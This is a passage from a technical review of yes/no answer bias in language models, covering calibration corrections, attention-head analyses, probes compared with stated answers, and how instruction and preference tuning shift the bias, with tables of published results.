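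In the simplest account of yes-bias, the margin is m(Q) = e(Q) + b, where e(Q) is the model's evidence about the question and b is a constant push towards one word. As with the moral dilemmas, this push matters most when the model is least sure.

One possible source of b is word frequency. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues described "common token bias", in which a model gives higher probability to words that were common in its training text. If "yes" was more common than "no" in that text, every margin would be slightly too high. If this explanation is correct, subtracting the same number from every margin should remove the bias.

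### Subtracting the model's preference

Bhatt and Ivanova tested this with two corrections. The generic correction measures the margin when the model sees no question at all, only the marker that begins a text, and subtracts it:

corrected m(Q) = m(Q) − m(no question).

The specific correction uses the model's average preference on a sample of n real questions from the same set:

c = (1/2n) × [sum of log P(yes | Qᵢ) − sum of log P(no | Qᵢ)].

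Subtracting c from the log-probability of "yes" and adding c to that of "no" lowers each margin by 2c, the average margin in the sample. (The paper gives the signs the other way round, which would double the average margin instead of removing it.) Bhatt and Ivanova estimated c on 80% of the questions and corrected the other 20%, then repeated this with a different 20% each time until they had corrected every question.

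They applied both corrections to their 16 models on the everyday-knowledge questions (COMPS) and the short-context questions (EWoK). The table shows the percentage change in average bias and accuracy. A −100% change in bias means the correction removed it exactly, and a larger decrease means the correction reversed it.

| Setting | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
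|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS, question alone | −151% | −13% | −102% | +1% |
| EWoK, question alone | −136% | −6% | −91% | +2% |
| COMPS, with two examples | −56% | +2% | −93% | +7% |
| EWoK, with two examples | −208% | −1% | −106% | +5% |

The generic correction overshot in three of the four settings. In the worst case, it reversed the bias and made it slightly larger than the original. The specific correction came within 10% of removing the bias in all four settings.

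The generic correction subtracts the same number from a model's margins in all four settings. If that number were the whole bias, the correction would work equally well in each. This isn't conclusive, because the preference for "yes" is measured at the start of a text. Few documents open with "Yes", and how often they do may differ from how often "yes" follows a question.

The changes of direction are stronger evidence that much of the bias depends on the questions and the prompt. Three of the four model families favored "yes" on COMPS but "no" on EWoK, so applying the same correction to both could reduce one bias only by enlarging the other. A fixed preference for one word may also contribute.

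### RBCorr and its rivals

Bhatt and Ivanova later generalized this correction into a method called RBCorr. It takes 100 questions on which each answer option is correct equally often and averages each option's log-probability over them. It then subtracts that average from the option's log-probability on every other question. They tried samples of 20 to 1,000 questions and found that using more than 100 added only slightly to the gains.

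They compared it with two older methods. Contextual calibration, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the prompt but replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", and treats the resulting probabilities as the model's bias. Batch calibration averages over a batch of real questions and updates the average as more arrive. The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

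| Question set | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Everyday knowledge (COMPS) | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| Short contexts (EWoK) | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |

On bAbI, the uncorrected model gave the same word to about 91% of the questions. Subtracting two numbers raised its accuracy to about 88%, so the model already distinguished most true propositions from false ones. After RBCorr, the bias scores on the four sets were at most about 0.04 in absolute value. The instruction-tuned version, which was less biased before correction, gained at most 6 points.

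Contextual calibration did worst on multiple-choice questions, where it lowered the base model's score by between 9.5 and 14 points. A model's answer to a placeholder evidently predicts its preference on real questions poorly.

The corrections did not transfer well either. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated a correction in one setting and applied it in another that differed only in the model, the prompt or the question set. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. About 10% of transfers to another model or another prompt succeeded, as did 22% of transfers to another question set. These were the easier cases, because they tested transfers only between models from the same family and between question sets with the same number of options.

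The criterion is strict, though, and the counts include multiple-choice sets on which the correction could not have helped much. Averaged over all attempts, accuracy stayed the same when the model or prompt changed and rose by about one point when the question set changed. A bias measured for one model on one test is therefore weak evidence of that model's bias under another prompt.

### Why the sample has to be balanced

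The specific correction and RBCorr rest on the assumption that an unbiased model would have an average margin of zero on the sample. That holds only if the sample contains as many true propositions as false ones. Suppose the margins average b + e on true propositions and b − e on false ones, and a share π of the sample is true. The average margin is then

b + (2π − 1)e,

which equals b only if π is one half.

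The correction fails on the fact-checking set with 470 false claims and 30 true ones. There π is 0.06, so the average margin is b − 0.88e. After the correction, the false claims have an average margin of −0.12e, barely below the cutoff, and the model would call many of them true. The correction removes the −0.88e as if it were a bias towards "no", but that term comes from the model correctly detecting that most of the claims are false.

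The researcher needs to know what share of the propositions in the sample are true, but doesn't need to know which ones. Even a balanced sample can mislead if the model has strong evidence for the true propositions but weak evidence against the false ones, because the average margin is then above zero without any bias.

### What a shift can and cannot repair

A correction of this kind adds the same number to every margin, so it leaves their order unchanged, and the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise or fall together. The accuracy it can recover depends on how well the margins rank true propositions above false ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true proposition has a higher margin than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and 1 for a perfect ranking.

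In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case. They asked Qwen 3 0.6B 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200, for a bias score of +1 and an accuracy of 50%.

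Yet the AUC of its margins was 0.89, so valid conclusions usually ranked higher than invalid ones. Both got a "yes" because every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The researchers then fitted a single new cutoff on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81%. Contextual calibration reached only 56%, and its estimate of the bias varied widely with the choice of placeholder.

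Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUC barely changed (0.88 to 0.89). This shift may be why examples reduced the bias in three of the four model families that Bhatt and Ivanova first tested. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any cutoff achieved, so reasoning did more than shift the margins.

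Villuri and colleagues repeated the test with five models, each under 18 combinations of question wording, answer words and option order, or 90 configurations in total. Accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was near chance, however good the ranking was. Changing the prompt could switch a model from answering all "yes" to all "no".

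No shift could repair some of the failures. Qwen 3 8B's replies to 113 of the 1,200 questions contained neither "yes" nor "no". When the labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 in one option order. It ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones, as if it had swapped the letters. Experiments that replace "yes" and "no" with letters, as several of the moral-dilemma studies do, have to check that the model applies the code correctly.

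These are logic problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. On factual questions, a cutoff can't help if the model never learned the fact. The method also requires the probabilities, which Bhatt and Ivanova could get only for models with public weights.

### Attention heads that favour "no"

A shift in the margins describes the bias but does not explain what inside the model produces it. One proposed mechanism is attention. A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads, which set how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. When a prompt includes the instruction "answer Yes or No", a head can give more weight to "No" than to "Yes".

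Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, built a measure of this. For a token i after the instruction, let Aᵢ(yes) and Aᵢ(no) be the weights that a head gives to the two answer words. The head's negative attention score is the sum over these tokens of

(Aᵢ(yes) + Aᵢ(no)) × log(Aᵢ(no) / Aᵢ(yes)).

The first factor is large when the head attends to the answer words, and the second is positive when it gives "No" more weight than "Yes". A token that gives "No" a weight of 0.3 and "Yes" a weight of 0.1 adds (0.3 + 0.1) × log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.44.

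They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions in three subjects: combining facts, mathematics and logic. The models tended towards "no", and the total score of a model's heads correlated with its confidence in "No" (0.36 to 0.63). For each model, 74% to 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same across the three subjects. This overlap is some evidence that part of the bias doesn't depend on the question. But the prompts for all three subjects contained the same kind of instruction, so the overlap might reflect that shared wording.

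Yu and colleagues then retrained the highest-scoring heads, one at a time, on questions the model had wrongly answered with "no". The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they published for Llama 3 8B.

| Question set | | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts (StrategyQA) | Before | 80% | 6% | −0.14 | 87.1% |
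| | After | 88% | 12% | 0.00 | 87.7% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Before | 34% | 25% | −0.41 | 53.7% |
| | After | 84% | 75% | +0.59 | 54.5% |

On StrategyQA, whose questions are the closest to factual ones, the retraining removed the bias. On the mathematics questions, it replaced a strong no-bias with an even stronger yes-bias, while accuracy stayed close to chance. The retraining had much the same effect as shifting a cutoff, and the shift was too large where the model knew little.

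Attention to "No" may also result from the model's choice rather than cause it. Yu and colleagues found that retraining randomly chosen heads worked less well, which suggests that the selected heads matter. But they also found versions of the retraining in which performance improved while the attention score got worse. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) adapted the score to questions about gender stereotypes. In three Qwen models, attention favoured whichever option the model chose, stereotypical or not. Heads would show this correlation whether they caused the answer or only reflected it.

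### "No" as a substitute for "I don't know"

The same group then studied when the bias towards "no" appears. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on seven question sets, most of them about general knowledge. For each model, they sorted the questions into those it answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those to which it responded that it didn't know. They then posed every question both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two full statements.

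One study measures the bias as half the difference between the model's lean towards "no" in the yes/no format and its lean towards the equivalent statement in the other format. The measure was positive, meaning a bias towards "no", in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set when the model lacked the knowledge. The bias was weaker when the model had an answer, right or wrong. Larger models weren't reliably less biased, since GPT-4o had a stronger bias than Mistral 7B. These results are some of the best evidence on factual questions. They are consistent with a constant push that decides the answer only when the evidence is weak, and with the finding that much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias on moral dilemmas is tied to the word "no".

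Offering the option "Unanswerable" shows that many of the "no" answers reflected missing knowledge. On questions whose correct answer was "yes" and for which Qwen 2.5 7B lacked the knowledge, the model dropped 94% of its "no" answers when given this option, but only 30% of its "yes" answers. However, it also dropped 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions for which it had the knowledge.

Supplying a relevant text reduced the bias, while asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased it. The increase is a problem for the attention account, because the average attention score of the three smaller models fell when they reasoned. Song and colleagues consider the two measures consistent because the score fell much less with reasoning than with a supplied text, but it still moved in the opposite direction from the bias.

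The closest parallel to yes-bias in text models comes from models that also process images. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) links the bias to excess attention, in the late layers, to the system prompt, the general instructions that come before the user's question. Redirecting this attention changed some answers from "yes" to "no". In one example, a model changed its answer in this way when asked whether a picture showed a normal scene, though its explanation described the scene as unusual both times. Because the intervention changed answers, it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is, but the finding may not apply to text-only models.

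### Truth inside the model and the spoken answer

If a model answers "yes" to both a true and a false statement, its activations (the numbers it computes for each token in each layer) may still differ between the two. Researchers look for a difference by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the statement is true.

Villuri and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the Qwen model that answered "yes" 1,200 times. On logical structures not seen in training, the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's own margin reached 0.89 without any training. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the probe's AUC was about 0.01 higher than the margin's. Most of the information that a probe can find is thus present in the answer probabilities, but the model's yes/no answers don't reflect it because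 the cutoff is in the wrong place.

The probe picked up plausibility as well as logic. A probe given the conclusions without the premises reached 0.82, because an edited sentence often sounds less plausible. On a second task, in which the model had to track an ant's moves on a grid, plausibility gave no clue to the answer. The model again answered "yes" every time, and on the longer paths the probe (0.58) did little better than the margin (0.54), so there was no hidden knowledge to recover.

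Ding and Zhang (2026) report a much wider gap in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They tested eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions about cause and effect in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as evidence that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

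A fixed preference for one word can't explain the whole range of scores. Since 47.5% of the correct answers were "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would score 47.5%, and one that always answered "no" would score 52.5%, the top of the range. A score of 35% means the answers ran against the evidence, presumably because they followed common sense. Fitting a new scale and cutoff to the probabilities barely helped. Qwen 2.5 7B got 26% right in the plain yes/no format and 99% when it chose between two options, labelled A and B, that stated the direction of cause and effect.

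The size of the gap is uncertain. In stricter controls on Qwen 2.5 14B, which separated causation from correlation, the model's stated answers were all correct, so there was no gap. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the question format, and probes trained on one wording transferred poorly to others.

For plain facts, the evidence is older and less direct. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) cites probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with average accuracies between 71% and 83%, but notes that probes generalise poorly to new kinds of data. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes often beat the model's answers because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they got more answers confidently right. This is close to what Villuri and colleagues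 found with logic. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that probes for truth may also track how coherent or likely a statement is. None of this work on facts isolates the statements where a model says "yes" to both a claim and its negation, which would test the idea directly.

### Scoring a statement without asking about it

Another way to avoid the answer words is to reverse the question. Instead of asking how likely "true" is after a statement, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, ask how likely the statement is after an introduction that announces a true claim and after one that announces a false claim. For a statement y, the evidence is

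E(y) = log P(y | introduced as true) − log P(y | introduced as false),

divided by the length of the statement in tokens and averaged over five versions of the introductions. To turn this into a probability of truth, they add log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of true statements, and apply the logistic function σ.

The subtraction cancels whatever affects both likelihoods equally, such as rare words. These effects were among the problems with using a single probability cutoff in the dispute over grammar judgments. Because the model never has to produce "yes" or "true", a preference for either word can't directly affect the score.

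Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, with 24 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They compared it with asking the model whether a statement was true and scoring the answer either by the probability of "True" alone or by that probability divided by the total for "True" and "False". The table gives averages over the eight languages. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of true statements. The Brier score is the average squared error, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

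| Method | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood contrast | 0.689 | 0.115 | 0.241 |
| Asking, "True" against "False" | 0.694 | 0.206 | 0.269 |
| Asking, "True" alone | 0.591 | 0.339 | 0.379 |

Asking a model outright ranks true and false statements as well as the likelihood contrast does, if the researcher compares "True" with "False". In English alone, the contrast did slightly better, at 0.778 against 0.744. The two methods differ mainly in their probabilities. Asking gave probabilities so inaccurate that answering 50% every time would have had a better Brier score. The contrast's Brier score was only slightly better than that of always answering 50%, and in Hindi and Thai its low calibration error came mostly from probabilities close to 50%.

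Srey and colleagues do not report how often each method would call a statement true, so it is unclear whether the contrast is itself biased toward one answer. One introduction could make almost every statement more likely than the other does, which would shift all the scores just as a preference for "yes" shifts the margins. The method also requires the share of true statements as an input. When they varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90% but kept assuming an even split, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. With the correct share, it fell to as little as 0.04.

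## Models before and after instruction and preference tuning

Many developers publish a base model alongside a tuned version of it. Researchers can test both on the same questions to see whether tuning creates the lean towards "yes" or "no". In the main comparisons, the tuned model has a bias on moral dilemmas that the base model lacks, but tuned models are on average less biased than their base models on factual questions.

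### A bias that appears after tuning

In their fourth study of moral judgment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers made by tuning the 70-billion-parameter base model on about 10 million answers that people gave in 160 psychology experiments. PsyPost reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. The yes–no bias was a lean towards "no", as in the earlier studies.

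Centaur's balanced answers suggest that the bias comes from what chatbot training teaches, not from further training in general. But Centaur was trained to imitate people, who show very little bias on these dilemmas, and its base model had none. There was no reason to expect this training to create a bias, so Centaur's results don't show which other kinds of tuning would.

The result fits a wider pattern. A large study by Binz and colleagues, covered in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, found that tuned assistants are worse at simulating people. Perhaps base models give balanced answers to dilemmas because people do, and tuning makes their answers less humanlike.

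Cheung and colleagues write that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use. One of them, Maximilian Maier, was more definite, telling PsyPost that efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had induced the biases. The comparison doesn't establish Maier's claim. It covers a single family of models, and the chatbot version of Llama had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so either could be responsible.

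### Can raters' preferences produce a yes-bias?

The usual case for blaming tuning is that raters reward agreement. A small formula shows what this argument needs in order to work.

Preference tuning usually balances two goals, a high predicted rating r and staying close to the starting model. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best possible trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For one-word answers, the margin m(Q) between "yes" and "no" therefore becomes

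new m(Q) = m(Q) + [r(Q, yes) − r(Q, no)]/β.

Real training only approximates this, but under the formula, raters would push the model towards "yes" if they rated "yes" above "no" on average over a balanced set of questions.

Raters' preference for agreement doesn't obviously have that effect, because a bare question contains no view for the model to agree with, and a rater who knows the answer will mark down a wrong "yes". Explaining yes-bias by sycophancy requires a further assumption, and two are plausible. Raters might treat a question as a hint about what the asker believes, since someone who asks whether a clause is valid may well hope that it is. Or the model might learn to agree with people and generalise this to affirming sentences.

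Some results appear to fit the argument. The yes rate on grammar questions was much higher for davinci-003 than for davinci-002, though the two aren't a controlled pair. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards affirming, described earlier, is better evidence that the behaviour can occur without a user's opinion. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measured that pull with five sets of labels at three reasoning settings. All fifteen estimates were between +0.16 and +0.42, with intervals that excluded zero. The paper does not call this sycophancy, because the prompts express no view to defer to. It had no base version of Luna to test, so the pull could come from pretraining or from any stage of tuning.

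Other results go against this. The tuned Llama leaned towards "no" on dilemmas, as did most of the other chat models that Cheung and colleagues tested. Cheung and colleagues also blame human preferences, and according to 404 Media, they warn that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be a poor guide to moral AI. Human preferences have therefore been used to explain leans in both directions. These explanations could both be right, because raters may like agreement in one setting and caution in another, but they predict nothing until someone measures what raters prefer. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the survey study by Tjuatja and colleagues found that RLHF made models less sensitive to the changes of wording that bias people.

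A researcher could easily test this directly by giving a reward model a balanced set of bare propositions and scoring "yes" and "no" as replies to each. The average difference between the two scores is the push that the formula describes. If it is close to zero on facts and negative on dilemmas, the argument from agreeable raters fails to explain yes-bias, but the argument from cautious raters could still be right.

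Training a model to avoid harm might also cause the lean towards "no". Chatbots learn to decline some requests, and that habit might carry over to moral questions. If so, models would tend to reject what the question proposes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the strongest lean in Huang's experiments, the lean nearly disappeared when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", so at least in that model it wasn't mainly a habit of rejecting. A habit of starting replies with "No" would fit better. There is no equivalent measurement for the Llama models.

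### A bias that shrinks after tuning

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) compared eight pairs of models on everyday knowledge (COMPS) and short contexts (EWoK). Each pair had a base model and a tuned version of the same size. They report the average difference in bias score between the two versions. The table also gives Cohen's d, which is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as large.

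| Setting | Mean difference in bias score | Equivalent change in yes rate | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS, question alone | −0.156 | 7.8 points | 1.31 |
| EWoK, question alone | −0.040 | 2.0 points | 0.29 |
| COMPS, with two examples | −0.146 | 7.3 points | 0.84 |
| EWoK, with two examples | −0.166 | 8.3 points | 0.74 |

Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that tuning reduces the bias in all four settings. The effect is large in two and small in one, but the values of d are rough because there are only eight pairs.

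The paper also doesn't state whether these averages use the signed bias scores or their absolute values. If they use absolute values, tuning brought the models closer to balance. If they use signed scores, the table shows only that tuned models said "no" more often. With the question alone, that would still mean less bias on COMPS, where every family leaned towards "yes", but mostly more bias on EWoK, where three of the four families leaned towards "no". The result would then be closer to what Cheung and colleagues found.

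The 2026 follow-up avoids this ambiguity because its measure is a distance, which can't be negative. In it, Bhatt and Ivanova found that tuned versions usually gave more balanced answers than base versions, and larger models gave more balanced answers than smaller ones. With two possible answers, the more common answer's share is 50% plus the distance. The next table shows this share for Llama 3.1 8B.

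| Question set | Commoner answer, base model | Commoner answer, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 91% | 63% |
| Short contexts (EWoK) | 81% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 70% | 66% |
| Everyday knowledge (COMPS) | 69% | 54% |

The distance also fell on the six question sets with three or four options, though only slightly on some. On SNLI, where the model labels how one sentence relates to another, the distance went from 0.333 to 0.305.

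Tuning probably raised Llama 3.1 8B's yes rate on bAbI from about 9% to about 37%, since the models generally leaned towards "no" on the yes/no sets. On dilemmas, tuning lowered a Llama 3.1 model's yes rate. So tuning must do more than make one of the two words more likely.

Tuning does not reliably remove the bias either. On the probability-reasoning benchmark, some current instruction-tuned and reasoning models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". In Huang's experiments, all 23 configurations had at least one bias whose interval excluded zero, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its pattern of biases. In the usual yes/no format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily towards "no", while its successor, Sonnet 5, hardly leaned at all. Two tuned models can thus differ by far more than the average base/tuned pair in the 2025 comparison.

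### Do tuned models simply know more?

Tuning might lower the bias score just by reducing how often a model has to guess. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) hint at this explanation when they connect their result with earlier work showing that instruction tuning improves how models represent world knowledge.

The explanation seems to fit the results for Llama 3.1 8B on bAbI. If the base model knew 18% of the answers and always guessed "no" on the rest, its accuracy would be 59% and it would answer "no" 91% of the time. If the tuned model knew 73% of the answers and guessed in the same way, its accuracy would be 86.6% and it would answer "no" 63% of the time. These figures match the published ones for both models.

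RBCorr, which corrects the base model's answer probabilities, raised its accuracy to 87.9%, so most of the base model's errors came from a misplaced cutoff between yes and no. If the model had had no idea about 82% of the questions, its margins between yes and no on them would have been unrelated to the truth, and no shift of the cutoff could have raised its accuracy much above 59%.

The other yes/no sets show much the same thing. The table compares the accuracy of the two versions before and after the correction.

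| Question set | Base, before | Tuned, before | Base, after | Tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| bAbI | 59.0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| COMPS | 79.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| EWoK | 65.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Average | 69.5% | 81.7% | 83.5% | 83.8% |

After correction, the tuned model's accuracy lead over the base model shrinks from 12 points to less than half a point. COMPS is the clearest case, because the correction did not improve the tuned model's accuracy on it. The corrected base model and the uncorrected tuned model are about equally accurate, so they seem to contain about the same amount of knowledge. But before correction, the base model gave its more common answer 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the tuned model.

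Tuning did improve the model in other ways. On EWoK, the tuned version still leads by 3 points after the correction. On the multiple-choice tests of school and university subjects, where neither version strongly favoured one letter, it scored 3 to 5 points higher. The real gain in knowledge or skill is plausibly about that size, which is much too small to account for the change on bAbI, so better knowledge explains little of the drop in bias for this pair of models. Bhatt and Ivanova don't give exact figures for any other pair, and a larger model might behave differently.

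### How both findings could be true

Both sides tested Llama 3.1, so differences between developers alone don't explain the disagreement. The two sides asked different questions and may also have recorded answers differently. The formula for preference tuning shows how these differences could produce both results.

Raters can reward a correct answer to a factual question but not to a dilemma, so on dilemmas nothing offsets any preference they have for one word. In an invented example, a base model has margins of −0.1 on true propositions, −0.3 on false ones, and −0.2 on both forms of every dilemma. It leans slightly towards "no" and barely distinguishes true propositions from false ones. Tuning adds 4 to the margin when "yes" is correct and subtracts 4 when "no" is correct. It also subtracts 1 on every question because raters slightly prefer "no". The table shows the model's bias scores,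 first when the researcher records the likelier word and then when they sample a word according to the probabilities.

| Version | Facts, likelier word | Facts, sampled | Dilemmas, likelier word | Dilemmas, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.00 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Tuned | 0.00 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.54 |

Tuning pushes the model towards "no" on every question. This removes a very large yes-bias when researchers test facts by recording the likelier word, as Bhatt and Ivanova do, but creates a no-bias when they sample the same model's answers to dilemmas.

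The explanation depends on how Cheung and colleagues recorded the models' answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* describes the bias as stable across repeated generations, which suggests that they sampled answers, at least from the chat models. If they instead recorded the more likely word for the base model, even a slight lean would have appeared as a large bias, so the absence of a large bias would mean that the base model had no consistent lean on dilemmas. This is also possible, since the same base model can lean in different directions on different question sets. Publishing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for all three versions on each dilemma would settle this.

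Indecision can also hide a bias. By Huang's formula for dilemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a bias score of −0.50 where its opinion is neutral. If its push towards "no" were the same but its answers changed ten times as gradually with its opinion, the score would be about −0.06. A base model that treats the question as text to continue, and answers partly at random, could have the same push towards one answer as its tuned version and look unbiased.

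Worked examples in the prompt are a less promising explanation for the disagreement. On COMPS, the tuned models' advantage was nearly the same with examples (0.146) as without (0.156), while on EWoK, examples made it about four times larger. Showing a base model that both answers occur may not have the same effect as tuning. Llama 3.1 8B saw one question answered "no" and one answered "yes" and still gave the same answer to 91% of the bAbI questions. The order of the examples doesn't explain the models' lean towards "no" either, because few-shot models tend to repeat the label of the last example, which was "yes" in all four yes/no prompts.

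Comparing the two versions on free replies might be fairer. Huang's tuned models gave coherent opinions when they could answer in their own words, which suggests that the forced choice between two words produces much of the bias. If so, the chatbot version of Llama may have stable opinions about the dilemmas and show the bias mainly in the forced-choice format. Base models are harder to test with free replies because they may not answer the question at all. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities that each model gives to two full sentences, each describing one course of action. This comparison would be meaningful only if the two sentences were about equally likely as English.

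The difference between instruction tuning and preference tuning might matter, but it can't explain the conflict within the Llama 3.1 family. The chatbot version in the dilemma study and the tuned 8B version in the factual one both come from Meta's release, and the comparisons treat that tuning as a single step. Perhaps learning from examples sets the cutoff for facts correctly and learning from ratings then makes the model more likely to answer "no", but the reverse would fit the data just as well.

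### What the published pairs can't separate

Tuning a base model for release can include worked examples, ratings, refusals and practice on tests. Developers rarely publish how many of the example answers begin with "yes" and how many with "no", so a change in yes-bias after tuning usually can't be traced to the balance between them.

The prompt also makes it difficult to compare base and chat models. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers for the user's turn and the model's, while a base model has mostly seen ordinary text. Using the chat layout for both versions handicaps the base model, and using plain text for both tests the chat model in a way its users never will. Giving each its natural layout changes the prompt along with the model, and the prompt alone can reverse a model's lean toward yes or no, as it did for the MPT models on COMPS.

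Sampling more pairs of base and tuned models won't solve these problems, because developers tend to tune their models in similar ways. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saves during training, would help. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, publishes many of these together with the training data. Bhatt and Ivanova included OLMo in their 2025 comparison, but they compared only base and tuned models.

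A researcher with checkpoints from every stage could test each one on the same balanced set of facts and the same flip pairs of dilemmas, and record the margins. If instruction tuning corrects the cutoff, the average margin on the facts should move towards zero during that stage, while the AUC of the margins stays roughly the same. If the tuned model instead knows more, the AUC should rise as the bias falls. If raters push the model towards one word, the average margin on the dilemmas should drift during preference tuning towards the word that the reward model scores higher.

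Checkpoints from pretraining would help test the idea that base models lean toward "yes" or "no" because of word frequency. A model probably learns how common the two words are long before it learns much about any particular subject, so a lean that comes from frequency should appear early and look similar on every question set. A lean that appears late, or that differs between subjects from the start, would need another explanation.

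Even a full set of checkpoints would show only when the yes-bias changed. Finding out which examples or ratings changed it requires training the same model again with different ones.

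## What training text contains, and experiments that change training data

Researchers can look for the source of a bias towards "yes" or "no" by counting what the training data contain, or by changing the data and retraining the model.

If the lean comes from pretraining, it should be strongest on questions the model knows nothing about. Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text, so its best guess on such a question is the share of similar questions in the text that have the answer "yes". If that share is π, the margin between the two words is

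m = log(π/(1 − π)).

The margin is +0.41 when π is 60%, zero when it is 50% and −0.41 when it is 40%. Recording only the likelier word can turn a slight preference into the same answer to every question, so a modest imbalance in the text could produce the extreme biases of models that are close to guessing.

### Three versions of the frequency explanation

In the simplest version, "yes" is more common than "no" in general, and π is the same for every question. Base models that learned from similar web text should then lean towards "yes" on every test. But most of the model families that Bhatt and Ivanova first tested leaned towards "yes" on one question set and "no" on the other, which a constant π can't produce.

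In another version, π depends on the kind of text that the prompt resembles, since quiz pages, interviews and customer forums may have different shares of "yes". This could account for the mixed signs, but it could also account for any other pattern, so it explains little until someone counts the answers in each kind of text.

The raw frequency of "no" in training text is a poor measure of how often it answers a question, because "no" is also a determiner, as in "no idea". People also answer yes/no questions without using either word ("It does"). For a useful count, researchers would need to find the yes/no questions, classify the replies and sort them by type of text. They could do this with OLMo's public training text and compare the result with the leans that Bhatt and Ivanova measured in the OLMo models. The training experiments below measure behaviour and don't include such a count for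 pretraining text.

The last version concerns true statements rather than the word "yes". Extending a suggestion by Dentella and colleagues about grammar, it holds that a model that has read mostly correct text might expect whatever it reads to be correct. Such a model would say "yes" when asked whether a doubtful claim is true and "no" when asked whether it is false. Scoring against an answer key would show a bias on the plain questions, while flip pairs would show none. The versions based on word frequency predict the same word for both questions.

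### Swapping the instruction data

Another prediction is that models with the same pretraining should share biases even after different tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement such as preferring what one already owns.

They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2, which goes with OLMo, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, and Flan, which goes with T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each dataset separately, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. The seed changes the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples. To save computing time, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used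 LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

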